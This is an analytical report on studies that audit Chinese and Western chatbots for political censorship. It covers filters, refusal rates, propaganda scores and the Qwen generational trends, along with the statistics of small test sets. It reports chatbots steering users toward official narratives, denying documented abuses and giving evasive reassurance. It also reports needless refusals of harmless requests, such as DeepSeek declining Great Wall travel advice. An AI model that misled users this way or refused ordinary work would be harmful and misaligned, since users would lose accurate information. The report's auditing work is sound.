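An earlier test by the China Media Project used no inserted text. Colville asked another Qwen model, Qwen3-Omni, three times each in English, Chinese and Danish whether negative international opinion about China was a national security risk. In Chinese and Danish, the model answered at length that such opinion was not a risk in itself but that the state needed to manage it. In English, it gave the official line all three times without answering the question, and attributed negative opinion to "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing".

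Colville suggests that the Chinese authorities, and Alibaba in obeying them, may treat English speakers as a priority audience. Nine answers to one question are enough to show that the language made a difference here, but they are weak evidence of motive. Language also changes the answers of models not suspected of serving Beijing. PBS reports that ChatGPT, asked in English whether China is a democracy, said that it is not generally considered one, while in Chinese it said that this depends on how you define democracy. The study behind that example found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the output.

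Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, reports almost identical results across languages. The press-freedom group tested three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The testers set each account's location to New York and its language to simplified Chinese, and gave every chatbot the same questions. They also asked in English, French and Japanese. The two groups' findings can both be true, because they tested different products with different questions, and neither finding supports a general rule about which language gets the most propaganda.

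### Three chatbots side by side

The comparison between chatbots is the most useful part of the Reporters Without Borders test. When the testers asked about China's place in the group's press freedom index (third from last in 2025), DeepSeek apologized and said its training did not cover the question. Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and added that the government guarantees freedom of expression. Ernie called Reporters Without Borders a "Western political instrument disguised as a defender of press freedom". DeepSeek's reply is a refusal that cites an inability, Qwen's mixes a fact with steering, and Ernie's is steering without an answer.

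DeepSeek refused most often and did so clearly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes misleading. Qwen dismissed reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as "baseless speculation", and Ernie called them rumours spread by hostile forces. Counting only refusals would have made DeepSeek look like the most censored of the three.

Reporters Without Borders gives no such count or rate, so readers can't tell how typical the quoted answers are. Some of its inferences also go too far. DeepSeek gave two nearly identical replies about Zhang Zhan, a journalist whom China imprisoned for documenting the Covid outbreak in Wuhan, and neither reply named her. The group says such answers seemed to come from an official database. But Naseh and colleagues got stock replies from a downloaded copy of R1, which shows that training can produce the same repetition.

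Evasion is even harder to identify in answers about recent news. In July 2025, at the height of a scandal over lead poisoning among hundreds of children, DeepSeek told the testers only that the government had taken steps to investigate. The group concluded that the chatbots had helped to suppress the story. But a model whose training ended before the scandal would have had no information about it unless the app searched the web, and the honest reply would then have been to say so. DeepSeek's reassurance is a fault either way, but it is poor evidence that the model was withholding information it had.

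Other replies show more directly that something was withheld. When asked to list China's Nobel laureates, DeepSeek named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as the name "Liu" began to appear. Its answer comparing Xi Jinping's leadership style with those of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin disappeared in the same way.

### Refusals that come from a filter

Text that appears and then vanishes suggests that the model wrote an answer and another program removed it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues observed this in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. In March 2025, they put 80 questions to five Chinese services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between each service's server and their own browser to compare what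 the server sent with what the screen showed.

The researchers found filters at several points. Some blocked the question before the model produced anything, others acted during or after a web search, and a third kind checked the answer as the model wrote it. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a normal answer naming Xi Jinping, and then a content warning replaced it on the screen. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the answers that the filter cut off were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the user's computer had often received almost the whole text.

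The researchers also noted refusals that came from the model itself, which the server sent as ordinary answers with no sign of a filter. The researchers call these observations anecdotal, so the last column below may be incomplete.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Blocks in 1,200 attempts | Refusals by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 504 | None listed |
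| Kimi | 117 | 384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 230 | 36 |
| Qwen | 62 | About 223 | 2 |
| Doubao | 14 | Not stated | 11 |

On these figures, most of what users of Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen would have called refusals came from filters rather than the models. A journalist who wrote that "the model refused" would usually have been wrong, although the service had refused. The finding that DeepSeek refuses more than its rivals may likewise reflect its filters more than the model itself.

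The wording of a refusal seldom shows whether it came from the model or a filter. Conference slides from Censored Planet Lab, the group behind the study, show what users saw after asking about mass surveillance in China. One message, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope", reads like a polite reply from the model, but the traffic contained a filter error. DeepSeek's own model, meanwhile, used exactly the same words in all 36 of its refusals. Noels and colleagues assume that identical apologies come from a filter, which would have misclassified all 36.

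Repeating a question helps somewhat in identifying the source of a refusal. Input filters, which check the question, were very consistent, and in four of the services they blocked the same questions in all five attempts. Output filters, which check the answer, depend on what the model writes, and only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered one did so every time. The models' own refusals appeared in about three out of five attempts. A refusal that appears in only some attempts could therefore come from the model or an output filter, while one that appears in every attempt probably comes from an input filter.

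Steered answers also vary. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, four of the five answers mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The fifth was that there had been no dismissal, only a normal rotation of officials. A reporter who asked only once could have published either version as Qwen's answer.

DeepSeek completed only 22 percent of its answers when it initiated a web search, against 88 percent when it did not. Search may not be the cause, since the questions that prompted it may have been more sensitive, but an auditor should still record whether it was on.

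Every service blocked slightly more questions overall in Chinese than in English, but this pattern did not hold for every question. Qwen's input filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but the service usually answered both in full when they were asked in Chinese.

These services change quickly, so the rates describe only March 2025. Most journalists can't decrypt network traffic, but they can record the screen to catch text that vanishes, repeat each question, and put it to a downloaded copy of the same model if there is one. Testing through a programming interface is less reliable, because the interface may have its own censorship. The anoni.net community's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a review of recent Qwen tests, notes that in May 2025 the commercial Qwen-Max returned many errors to SpeechMap, a public research project,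 which took them as a sign of an extra layer of censorship in the interface.

### One name, hundreds of models

CBS News reported in October 2026 that Qwen, "downloaded over 3 billion times", contained China-friendly narratives and did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The summary of the story, *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, says Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

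A model's failure to answer a question about Tiananmen doesn't show that it lacks information about it. The figure of 3 billion downloads covers the whole Qwen family, which includes more than 460 open models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). A test of one model therefore doesn't describe all the models counted in that figure.

Two companies published figures for individual Qwen models that month. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) gives results from Hirundo, which removes what it calls Chinese Communist Party alignment from models. Hirundo's test, CCPC-500, has 500 questions. The other company, Interpretic AI, put questions from Pan and Xu's set to a newer Qwen model in Chinese and counted the 113 that were politically sensitive. Both companies also tested their own modified versions of the models.

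| Model | Test | Original: share flagged | Modified: share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | CCPC-500 | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | CCPC-500 | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |

One Qwen model had almost twice the rate of another on the same test. The CCPC-500 figures also count censored and slanted answers together, so a model that always refuses could score the same as one that always gives propaganda.

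Both companies have a stake in the results, since each publishes a fix for the fault it measures. Interpretic used a language model as its judge but did not name the model or say whether people had checked its labels. Interpretic does warn that a substantive answer may still be wrong. As of 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team.

### Counting debunks, silences and repetitions

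NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses a more systematic design. It puts claims it has already established to be false to the chatbots in three ways each, as an innocent question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. It then records whether the chatbot debunks the claim, repeats it or gives no information about it. In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims, which produced 300 answers, and compared the results with those of a year earlier.

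| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no response on it | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Repeated it, as a share of substantive answers | 26% | 35% |

The last row is calculated from the others. NewsGuard's headline finding was that the rate of false information had nearly doubled, from 18 to 35 percent. But the chatbots had also stopped declining to answer. Among answers that addressed the claim, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, so roughly half of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined. The rate of debunks also rose. NewsGuard attributes much of the change to web search, which lets chatbots discuss current events but also exposes them to unreliable pages.

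Whether that is an improvement depends on the user, since a false answer is harder to notice than a missing one. Reporting the three outcomes separately shows this trade-off, which a single accuracy score would not. The trend is less reliable than the categories, because NewsGuard updates the false claims it tests to keep up with the news, and one year's claims may be harder than another's.

An audit's result can depend mostly on which claims it tests. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, and the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), tested four chatbots and found Kremlin-linked falsehoods in only 5 percent of answers. They argue that chatbots draw on Pravda where reliable sources have written little. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew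 the network had spread, so its test shows how chatbots handle that material when someone asks about it, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. The test also doesn't show whether a chatbot's developer intended it to repeat a falsehood.

### Grok's published instructions

Intent is easier to study when a company publishes its instructions, as xAI has done for Grok since the "white genocide" episode.

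For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. The research organisation NORC had written the questions to measure bias. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. On 10 July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead.

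The owner objected to a particular answer, said he would change it, and the answer changed. This sequence is much stronger evidence of deliberate steering than a strange answer alone. The leftward shifts also show that a developer may not get exactly the slant it intends.

An auditor who relies on published instructions can still misidentify the cause of a chatbot's behavior. In early July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, and xAI deleted the line, which many observers blamed for the posts. On 12 July, xAI attributed the posts to a separate update, live for 16 hours, in the software that ran the bot on X. That update told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people. If xAI's account is right, an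 auditor who tested only the published line would have tested the wrong instruction.

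## Surveys that put the same questions to many models

In a survey, researchers ask every model the same questions and report the share of answers in each category, so they can compare models in a way that a handful of quoted replies doesn't allow. The survey's value depends mostly on whether they count refusals separately from endorsements of an official position, and on how many different questions they ask.

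### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch's reports on China for 2015 to 2022, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, but could not complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot. DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025 and the other seven models from 2023.

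| Model | Refused, when asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | About 8% |
| Three GPT models | 0% to under 3% | 6% to 10% |
| Two Llama 2 models | Up to 2.8% | Not measured |

The American models almost always answered. The Chinese models varied so much that a group average would not describe any of them well.

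BaiChuan also gave the shortest answers, averaging 172 characters, and GPT-4o gave the longest. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter after Pan and Xu removed refusals, which are short and pull the average down. The two groups wrote answers of similar length on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models are not simply brief about everything.

BaiChuan's low inaccuracy rate is probably misleading. Pan and Xu give it as a percentage of the model's responses. If those responses include refusals, only 40 percent of them were actual answers, and about a fifth of those answers were completely inaccurate. The same calculation gives about a third for DeepSeek and a tenth or less for the GPT models.

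Some refused requests had no obvious link to politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it declined, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

The survey has no category for endorsement, so ChatGLM's 10 percent refusal rate may hide a good deal of steering.

### What the comparison can show about causes

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation explains much of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models, and they check some other explanations. If the Chinese-language text that models learn from caused the gap, it should appear mainly when people ask in Chinese. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers caused the gap, Chinese models should also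 refuse harmless questions. But they refused the 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, much less often than the full set.

That second check doesn't rule out a lack of training data as the reason for refusals. Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics by judgement and then confirmed on Baidu, a censored search engine, that information about them was available in China, so Chinese training text about them is also plentiful. A model would refuse less on these 30 topics if its developer had restricted only the sensitive topics, but also if its training data contained too little about the sensitive topics for it to answer. The comparison between languages doesn't fully settle the matter, because a developer can filter English training text too.

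The version of ChatGLM in the survey came out before China's rules for chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released later. This also suggests that the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

They describe their study as observational and cross-sectional, and say it "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulatory pressure and the models' behaviour. They compared models from different companies but did not choose which companies were subject to the rules. The results do make regulation a more plausible cause than poor engineering.

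### Whether a model refuses or endorses

In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. An automated judge recorded whether each answer was balanced, repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position, avoided the question or refused. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article on the study, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17 to 41 percent of the time.

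Models within that range behaved very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, asked about censorship in the United States, began with a fairly balanced account of America and ended by defending China's management of the internet as a way to keep society stable.

A fair comparison for the Chinese models is with the scores of Western models, not with 100 percent. Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, gave balanced answers 92 percent of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 70 percent of the time. Either Claude handled these subjects badly or the judge set a high bar, and either way a model can miss the "balanced" category without any Chinese censorship. Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models, but it has published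 its method and sample answers so others can check the work.

In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek using different questions. Ozerov's write-up reports that DeepSeek's latest model often refused on political topics, while most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. This split is more credible because two separate tests agree.

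Vals also found exceptions among both Chinese and non-Chinese models. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and described the violations as extensively documented by the United Nations, journalists and researchers. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese government's account. In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

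The way a survey collects answers can change its result. When Vals forced models to reply only yes or no, their scores changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. When Vals ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less. Refusal and endorsement rates from a plain question-and-answer test may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves inside another product.

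### A censorship score that refusals can lower

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how much models endorse Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points, but does not report refusals separately. It lists talking points for each question, and its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that a model agrees with. In CAISI's November 2025 test, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

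An earlier round tested three DeepSeek models with 190 free-response questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading party narratives at a rate of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for American models. NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. That ratio sounds dramatic partly because the American rates are so low.

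CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, which is misleading for a model that often refuses. A plain refusal repeats no talking points, so under CAISI's definition it should score zero, the same as a fully factual answer. Suppose one model refuses two-thirds of the questions and agrees with 30 percent of the talking points in the rest, while another answers everything and agrees with 15 percent. The first scores 10 and the second scores 15, although the first withholds far more and is twice as slanted when it answers.

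DeepSeek V4 Pro would be an obvious test of this problem because it refuses often, but CAISI's evaluation of it (CAISI, 2026) doesn't include a political score. Neither does CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The two earlier rounds can't be compared with each other because CAISI added questions and talking points in between.

The agency also has a stake in the comparison. The White House directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary described the work in the DeepSeek announcement as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to publish the questions and the judge's labels, as Pan and Xu did with their prompts and data.

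*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Some Chinese models refused completely and others repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account, but here too, a single score out of ten can't show which a low-scoring model did. Only GPT-4o Mini earned full marks in both languages, and full marks on a disputed question depend on what the researchers took to be the right answer.

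### Four models on the same Chinese questions

A much smaller comparison by Frank shows most clearly how differently models respond. Frank asked four open-weight models the same accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese about eight subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and people coded the answers. An answer could fall into more than one category, so the rows can add up to more than 100 percent.

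| Model | Refused | Evasive | Propaganda | Wrong facts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0% | 12% | 94% | 22% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 41% | 78% | 34% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 59% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

Counting only refusals would have ranked these models almost in reverse order of accuracy. GLM-4, the only one that refused any questions, was by far the most accurate. Qwen answered every question, nearly always with propaganda.

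Phi-4-mini comes from an American company with no duty to follow Chinese rules, yet it avoided the point in 59 percent of its answers, so a high evasion rate alone doesn't show the influence of those rules. It is the smallest of the four models, and it may have been unsure of the facts or trained to be careful with heated questions. Frank's coders also agreed least on evasion, which makes the 59 percent less reliable than the figures for propaganda.

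Human and automated coding differed even on what counted as a refusal. Frank's automated count, also on 16 Chinese questions, recorded four refusals by Phi-4-mini, whereas the human coders recorded none. A program evidently counts some replies as refusals that a person would call evasions.

Each model contributed 32 answers to the table, but these appear to be 16 questions asked twice, once to the original model and once to a copy with an unrelated change to its internal activations. The propaganda count was 29 out of 64 in both conditions. With 16 questions, one different answer changes a model's rate by about 6 points. A change that size hardly affects the gap between 94 percent and zero, but it makes the order of Qwen and DeepSeek uncertain.

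Those two models are not fully independent examples either. DeepSeek made the 7B version of R1 by training one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on R1's answers, so some of its propaganda may come from Alibaba. The results are also weak evidence about the full-size R1 or newer models from the same companies.

### How many questions are enough

For a rate *p* measured on *n* questions, an approximate 95 percent margin of error is:

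margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when the true rate is one half:

| Questions | Margin at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 points |
| 16 | ±25 points |
| 32 | ±17 points |
| 145 | ±8 points |
| 967 | ±3 points |

Repeating a question doesn't shrink this margin of error. Pan and Xu's 100 conversations give a precise estimate of how often BaiChuan refuses their 145 questions, but the 14,500 answers cover only those questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample. Researchers usually pick questions because they expect problematic answers, so even Aleph Alpha's 967 questions can't measure how often ordinary users would get slanted answers.

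A larger test by Frank shows how badly a small set of questions can mislead. Frank screened 46 models from 28 developers with questions sensitive in China and matched questions about other countries. Each model's gap was the share of Chinese subjects it censored minus the share of matched foreign subjects it censored. Frank began with eight questions of each kind, then expanded the set to 32.

| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
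|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu's Ernie | −50 points | +74 points |

The first screen used only eight questions, so one changed answer moved the gap by 12.5 points. In that screen, 14 models appeared to have large gaps, and several appeared to censor Western subjects more than Chinese ones. With 32 questions, most of the large gaps disappeared. Ernie had seemed to protect Western governments, but on the larger set it tied with Qwen3-8B for the largest gap in the other direction.

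Frank attributes the swings to noise, but the random selection of questions can't easily explain all of them. If Kimi K2 censored about one Chinese question in ten, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of censoring seven out of eight randomly chosen ones. The first eight questions were probably unrepresentative, or something else changed between the runs. Frank reached the models through OpenRouter, where the host running a model can vary, and eight of the 46 models returned too many errors to use. An auditor who sees a swing this large should read the raw answers before blaming the sample size.

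Of the 38 usable models, 29 had gaps of less than 10 points in either direction, including all the leading Western ones. Four had gaps above 20 points: Ernie, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Meituan and, unexpectedly, Amazon's Nova, at 38 points. Frank suggests that Nova may have absorbed the pattern from its training data, but has not tested this.

Four more models had gaps between 10 and 20 points, which is weak evidence. A 16-point gap is five questions out of 32. If a model treated five matched pairs differently and the direction of each difference were random, all five would go the same way about one time in 16. The questions were also in English, in which several Chinese models censor less, so a model with a small gap here could have a larger one in Chinese.

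### Slants in models from outside China

Western models can also repeat the Chinese government's account. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, November 2026) reports on more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, the French model Mistral Medium denied that they existed, or just answered "no", in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, and American models did so in 2 of 138 answers.

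Aleph Alpha had rated a different Mistral model as balanced 92 percent of the time, so knowing who developed a model is a poor substitute for testing it. Mendès France also tested GLM, a Chinese model that Mistral offers to its customers, and found "propaganda or refusal" in 64 percent of its answers in Chinese and 47 percent in English. Because these figures combine the two categories, it is unclear whether GLM mostly refused or mostly produced propaganda.

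Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of the answers from an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. It blames training examples that Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek and Qwen. Jarvis AI reports that these made up about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples, or 0.04 percent. Such a small share could still matter if it supplied most of what the model learned about answering questions on China, but Aleph Alpha has not shown that it did. Testing this would require retraining the model without those examples.

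Surveys of other countries' politics are rarer. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to "Tell me about" 2,371 political figures. The models included GigaChat, from the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3 percent were refusals and 8.8 percent were hallucinations. For some providers, however, refusals and omissions were much more common for figures from the provider's own country.

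The home-country pattern is more informative than a high refusal rate would be, because a model that is cautious about politicians in general should be cautious about foreign ones too. The pattern doesn't prove intent, and Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without requiring it to be deliberate. They also found that models tended either to refuse or to leave things out, and seldom did both, so a survey that measured only one would miss some of the models that restrict information. They tested Google's Gemini both with its adjustable safety filters off and with the default settings, because people who use the app can't switch the filters off.

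Fortune (2026) reports that a wider audit by Waight and colleagues used 6,051 prompts across 37 countries. In Ozerov's summary, the audit found that models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom when asked in that country's language. If so, China would be the best-studied case of a more general problem.

### How developers score their own models

American developers have tested their own models too, mostly on American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. An AI judge scored the answers for five forms of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed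 signs of political bias, but most of those answers had nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political sides. A judge model compared the two answers for quality and effort, and separately recorded whether the tested model acknowledged counterarguments and whether it refused. Refusals need a separate measure because a model that refused both sides would treat them equally while helping neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs and refused 3 percent of the time. It was also the main judge, although Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including one from OpenAI.

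Paired requests work well for disputes in which both sides have a fair claim to be heard. On Tiananmen, however, a model could score high for even-handedness by putting as much effort into denying the killings as into presenting the documented record, so an audit of state censorship also needs a list of established facts.

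## Comparisons of successive releases of the same model family

Comparing a company's successive models can show whether its censorship is changing form. Frank argues that this happened in Alibaba's Qwen family, where refusals fell to zero over three generations while steering rose to the maximum. A much larger study of Qwen models that accept pictures also found that steering rose. In both studies, the evidence that steering replaced refusals is much weaker than the evidence that steering rose.

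### Sixteen questions in Chinese

Frank asked four Qwen models the same 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. An AI judge scored the substantive answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points).

| Model | Release | Refusals, of 16 | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
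| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose in the second generation before falling to zero. Frank's headline drop, from 25 percent to zero, is measured from that second generation. The first generation had only one refusal, so the drop from there is from one to none. Refusal rates for Frank's English questions also rose and then fell, at about 6, 12.5, 0 and 0 percent in successive generations.

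Even the fall from four refusals to none could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models were equally likely to refuse. Four refusals can fall among 32 answers in 35,960 ways. In 1,820 of these all four belong to Qwen3-8B, and in another 1,820 all four belong to the newer model:

p = (1,820 + 1,820) / 35,960 ≈ 0.10

A model that refused none of 16 questions may still refuse such questions up to about 20 percent of the time. At a 20 percent refusal rate, it would answer 16 in a row about 3 percent of the time.

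Pooling the two Qwen3.5 models gives 0 refusals in 32 answers and a p of about 0.01, but the 32 answers are not independent, because both models answered the same 16 questions and probably had similar post-training. Frank also notes that two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that the judge tagged as resembling refusals. If they count as refusals, the number falls from four to two, and p is about 0.65.

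The steering scores had little room to rise because Qwen2.5 already answered 15 of the 16 questions, and human coders labelled 94 percent of its answers propaganda. Steering was this family's main form of censorship even in the oldest model tested, so it did not replace refusal in later releases. A single AI judge gave the perfect 5.00 scores, and no human checked them. Frank calls the Qwen pattern "a suggestive trend", which is about right for steering but overstates the evidence on refusals.

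### Four generations shown photographs

Yang and colleagues collected 21,708 answers from nine models that accept pictures, seven of them Chinese. Four of the nine were successive Qwen generations, with 2,412 answers each. The models described photographs, including cropped and simplified versions of some, and in a separate task they introduced people and events given only their names. Each model did every task in Chinese and English, three times over. In the table, "framing" means steering towards the government's account.

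| Model | Refusal | Framing | Median length of answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Framing rose almost sevenfold, far more than chance could explain. When a second AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, relabelled every answer, the rise was 5.4-fold. But the trend across releases rests on only four points. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, two of which are perfectly sorted, so a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 2/24, or 0.083. Yang and colleagues got that value for framing and call the pattern descriptive.

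They also describe newer models as replacing refusal with reframing, but most of the new steering replaced ordinary answers, many of them short and incomplete. Framing rose by 28 percentage points, while the oldest model refused only 9 percent of the time. Even if every refusal had turned into a steered answer, at least 19 points of the rise would have come from prompts that the oldest model had answered without steering.

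The refusal rates also rest mostly on a small part of the study. Naming a subject in text, a task that covered 52 subjects, made up about one in eight trials but produced nearly four-fifths of all refusals. If the Qwen models followed the overall pattern, the rise and fall of their refusals depends mostly on those 52 subjects.

Several things besides Alibaba's policy changed between the releases. The models grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters. The architecture also changed, because Alibaba merged its separate line of image-reading models into one general model. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before answering by default, and Yang and colleagues switched this off to compare all nine models more fairly, but people who use the default setting may get different answers. The researchers suggest testing several sizes of one generation, and the same generation with and without reasoning. The two sizes of Qwen3.5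 that Frank tested scored the same, but both were at the top of the scale, where a difference couldn't show.

Better image recognition may also explain some of the rise. A model can repeat the official line about a photographed protest only if it recognises the protest, and a newer model probably recognises more of them. Comparing the generations only on the task that names the subject would remove this problem.

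Longer answers also leave more room for a slanted sentence. Shown a memorial march for Tibetans who had burned themselves to death, Qwen3.5-9B described the placards and scarves accurately for about 900 characters, then blamed the "Dalai clique" and foreign anti-China forces. An older model that stopped after 200 characters might never have reached that point. Length can't fully explain the rise in framing, because framing rose by more than 11 points between the last two generations while the answers got slightly shorter.

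Yang and colleagues worry that users can't see this kind of censorship, but their results suggest it has become somewhat easier to spot. The share of steered answers with open endorsement, such as official slogans, rose from 47 percent in the first generation to 75 percent in the fourth. Readers who know the slogans would notice them, but someone trying to learn about Tibet might not.

### What agreement between the studies adds

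Both studies found more steering in each newer Qwen generation. One used pointed questions and the other mostly neutral requests to describe a picture, and they used different AI judges. The rise is therefore unlikely to be just the result of one set of questions or one judge.

Frank's test and the picture study found opposite changes in refusals. In Frank's test, refusals rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. In the picture study, they fell and then rose. Both results may be right, because the studies used different tasks and, for the earlier generations, different models. But together the results don't support a steady decline in refusals.

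The two studies are also not fully independent. Both series contain only Alibaba models and end with Qwen3.5-9B, so a single decision at Alibaba about training data could have produced both rises. The studies can't show that Chinese developers in general are giving up refusal, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions in 2026, is a clear counterexample.

China's national standard gives developers a reason to reduce refusals, since it limits them to 5 percent of the questions a model should answer. The standard doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-VL had the lowest refusal rate of the four Qwen generations in the picture study, because the model came out in September 2025 and the standard took effect that November. Alibaba could have prepared early, but that can't be inferred from the refusal rates alone.

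### Changes without a new release

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes by sending the same prompts to several models every two weeks. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, mostly taken from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, with 20 more that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Each prompt asks the model to repeat a page word for word. The researchers fixed the version of every page so that later edits to Wikipedia wouldn't be mistaken for changes in the model.

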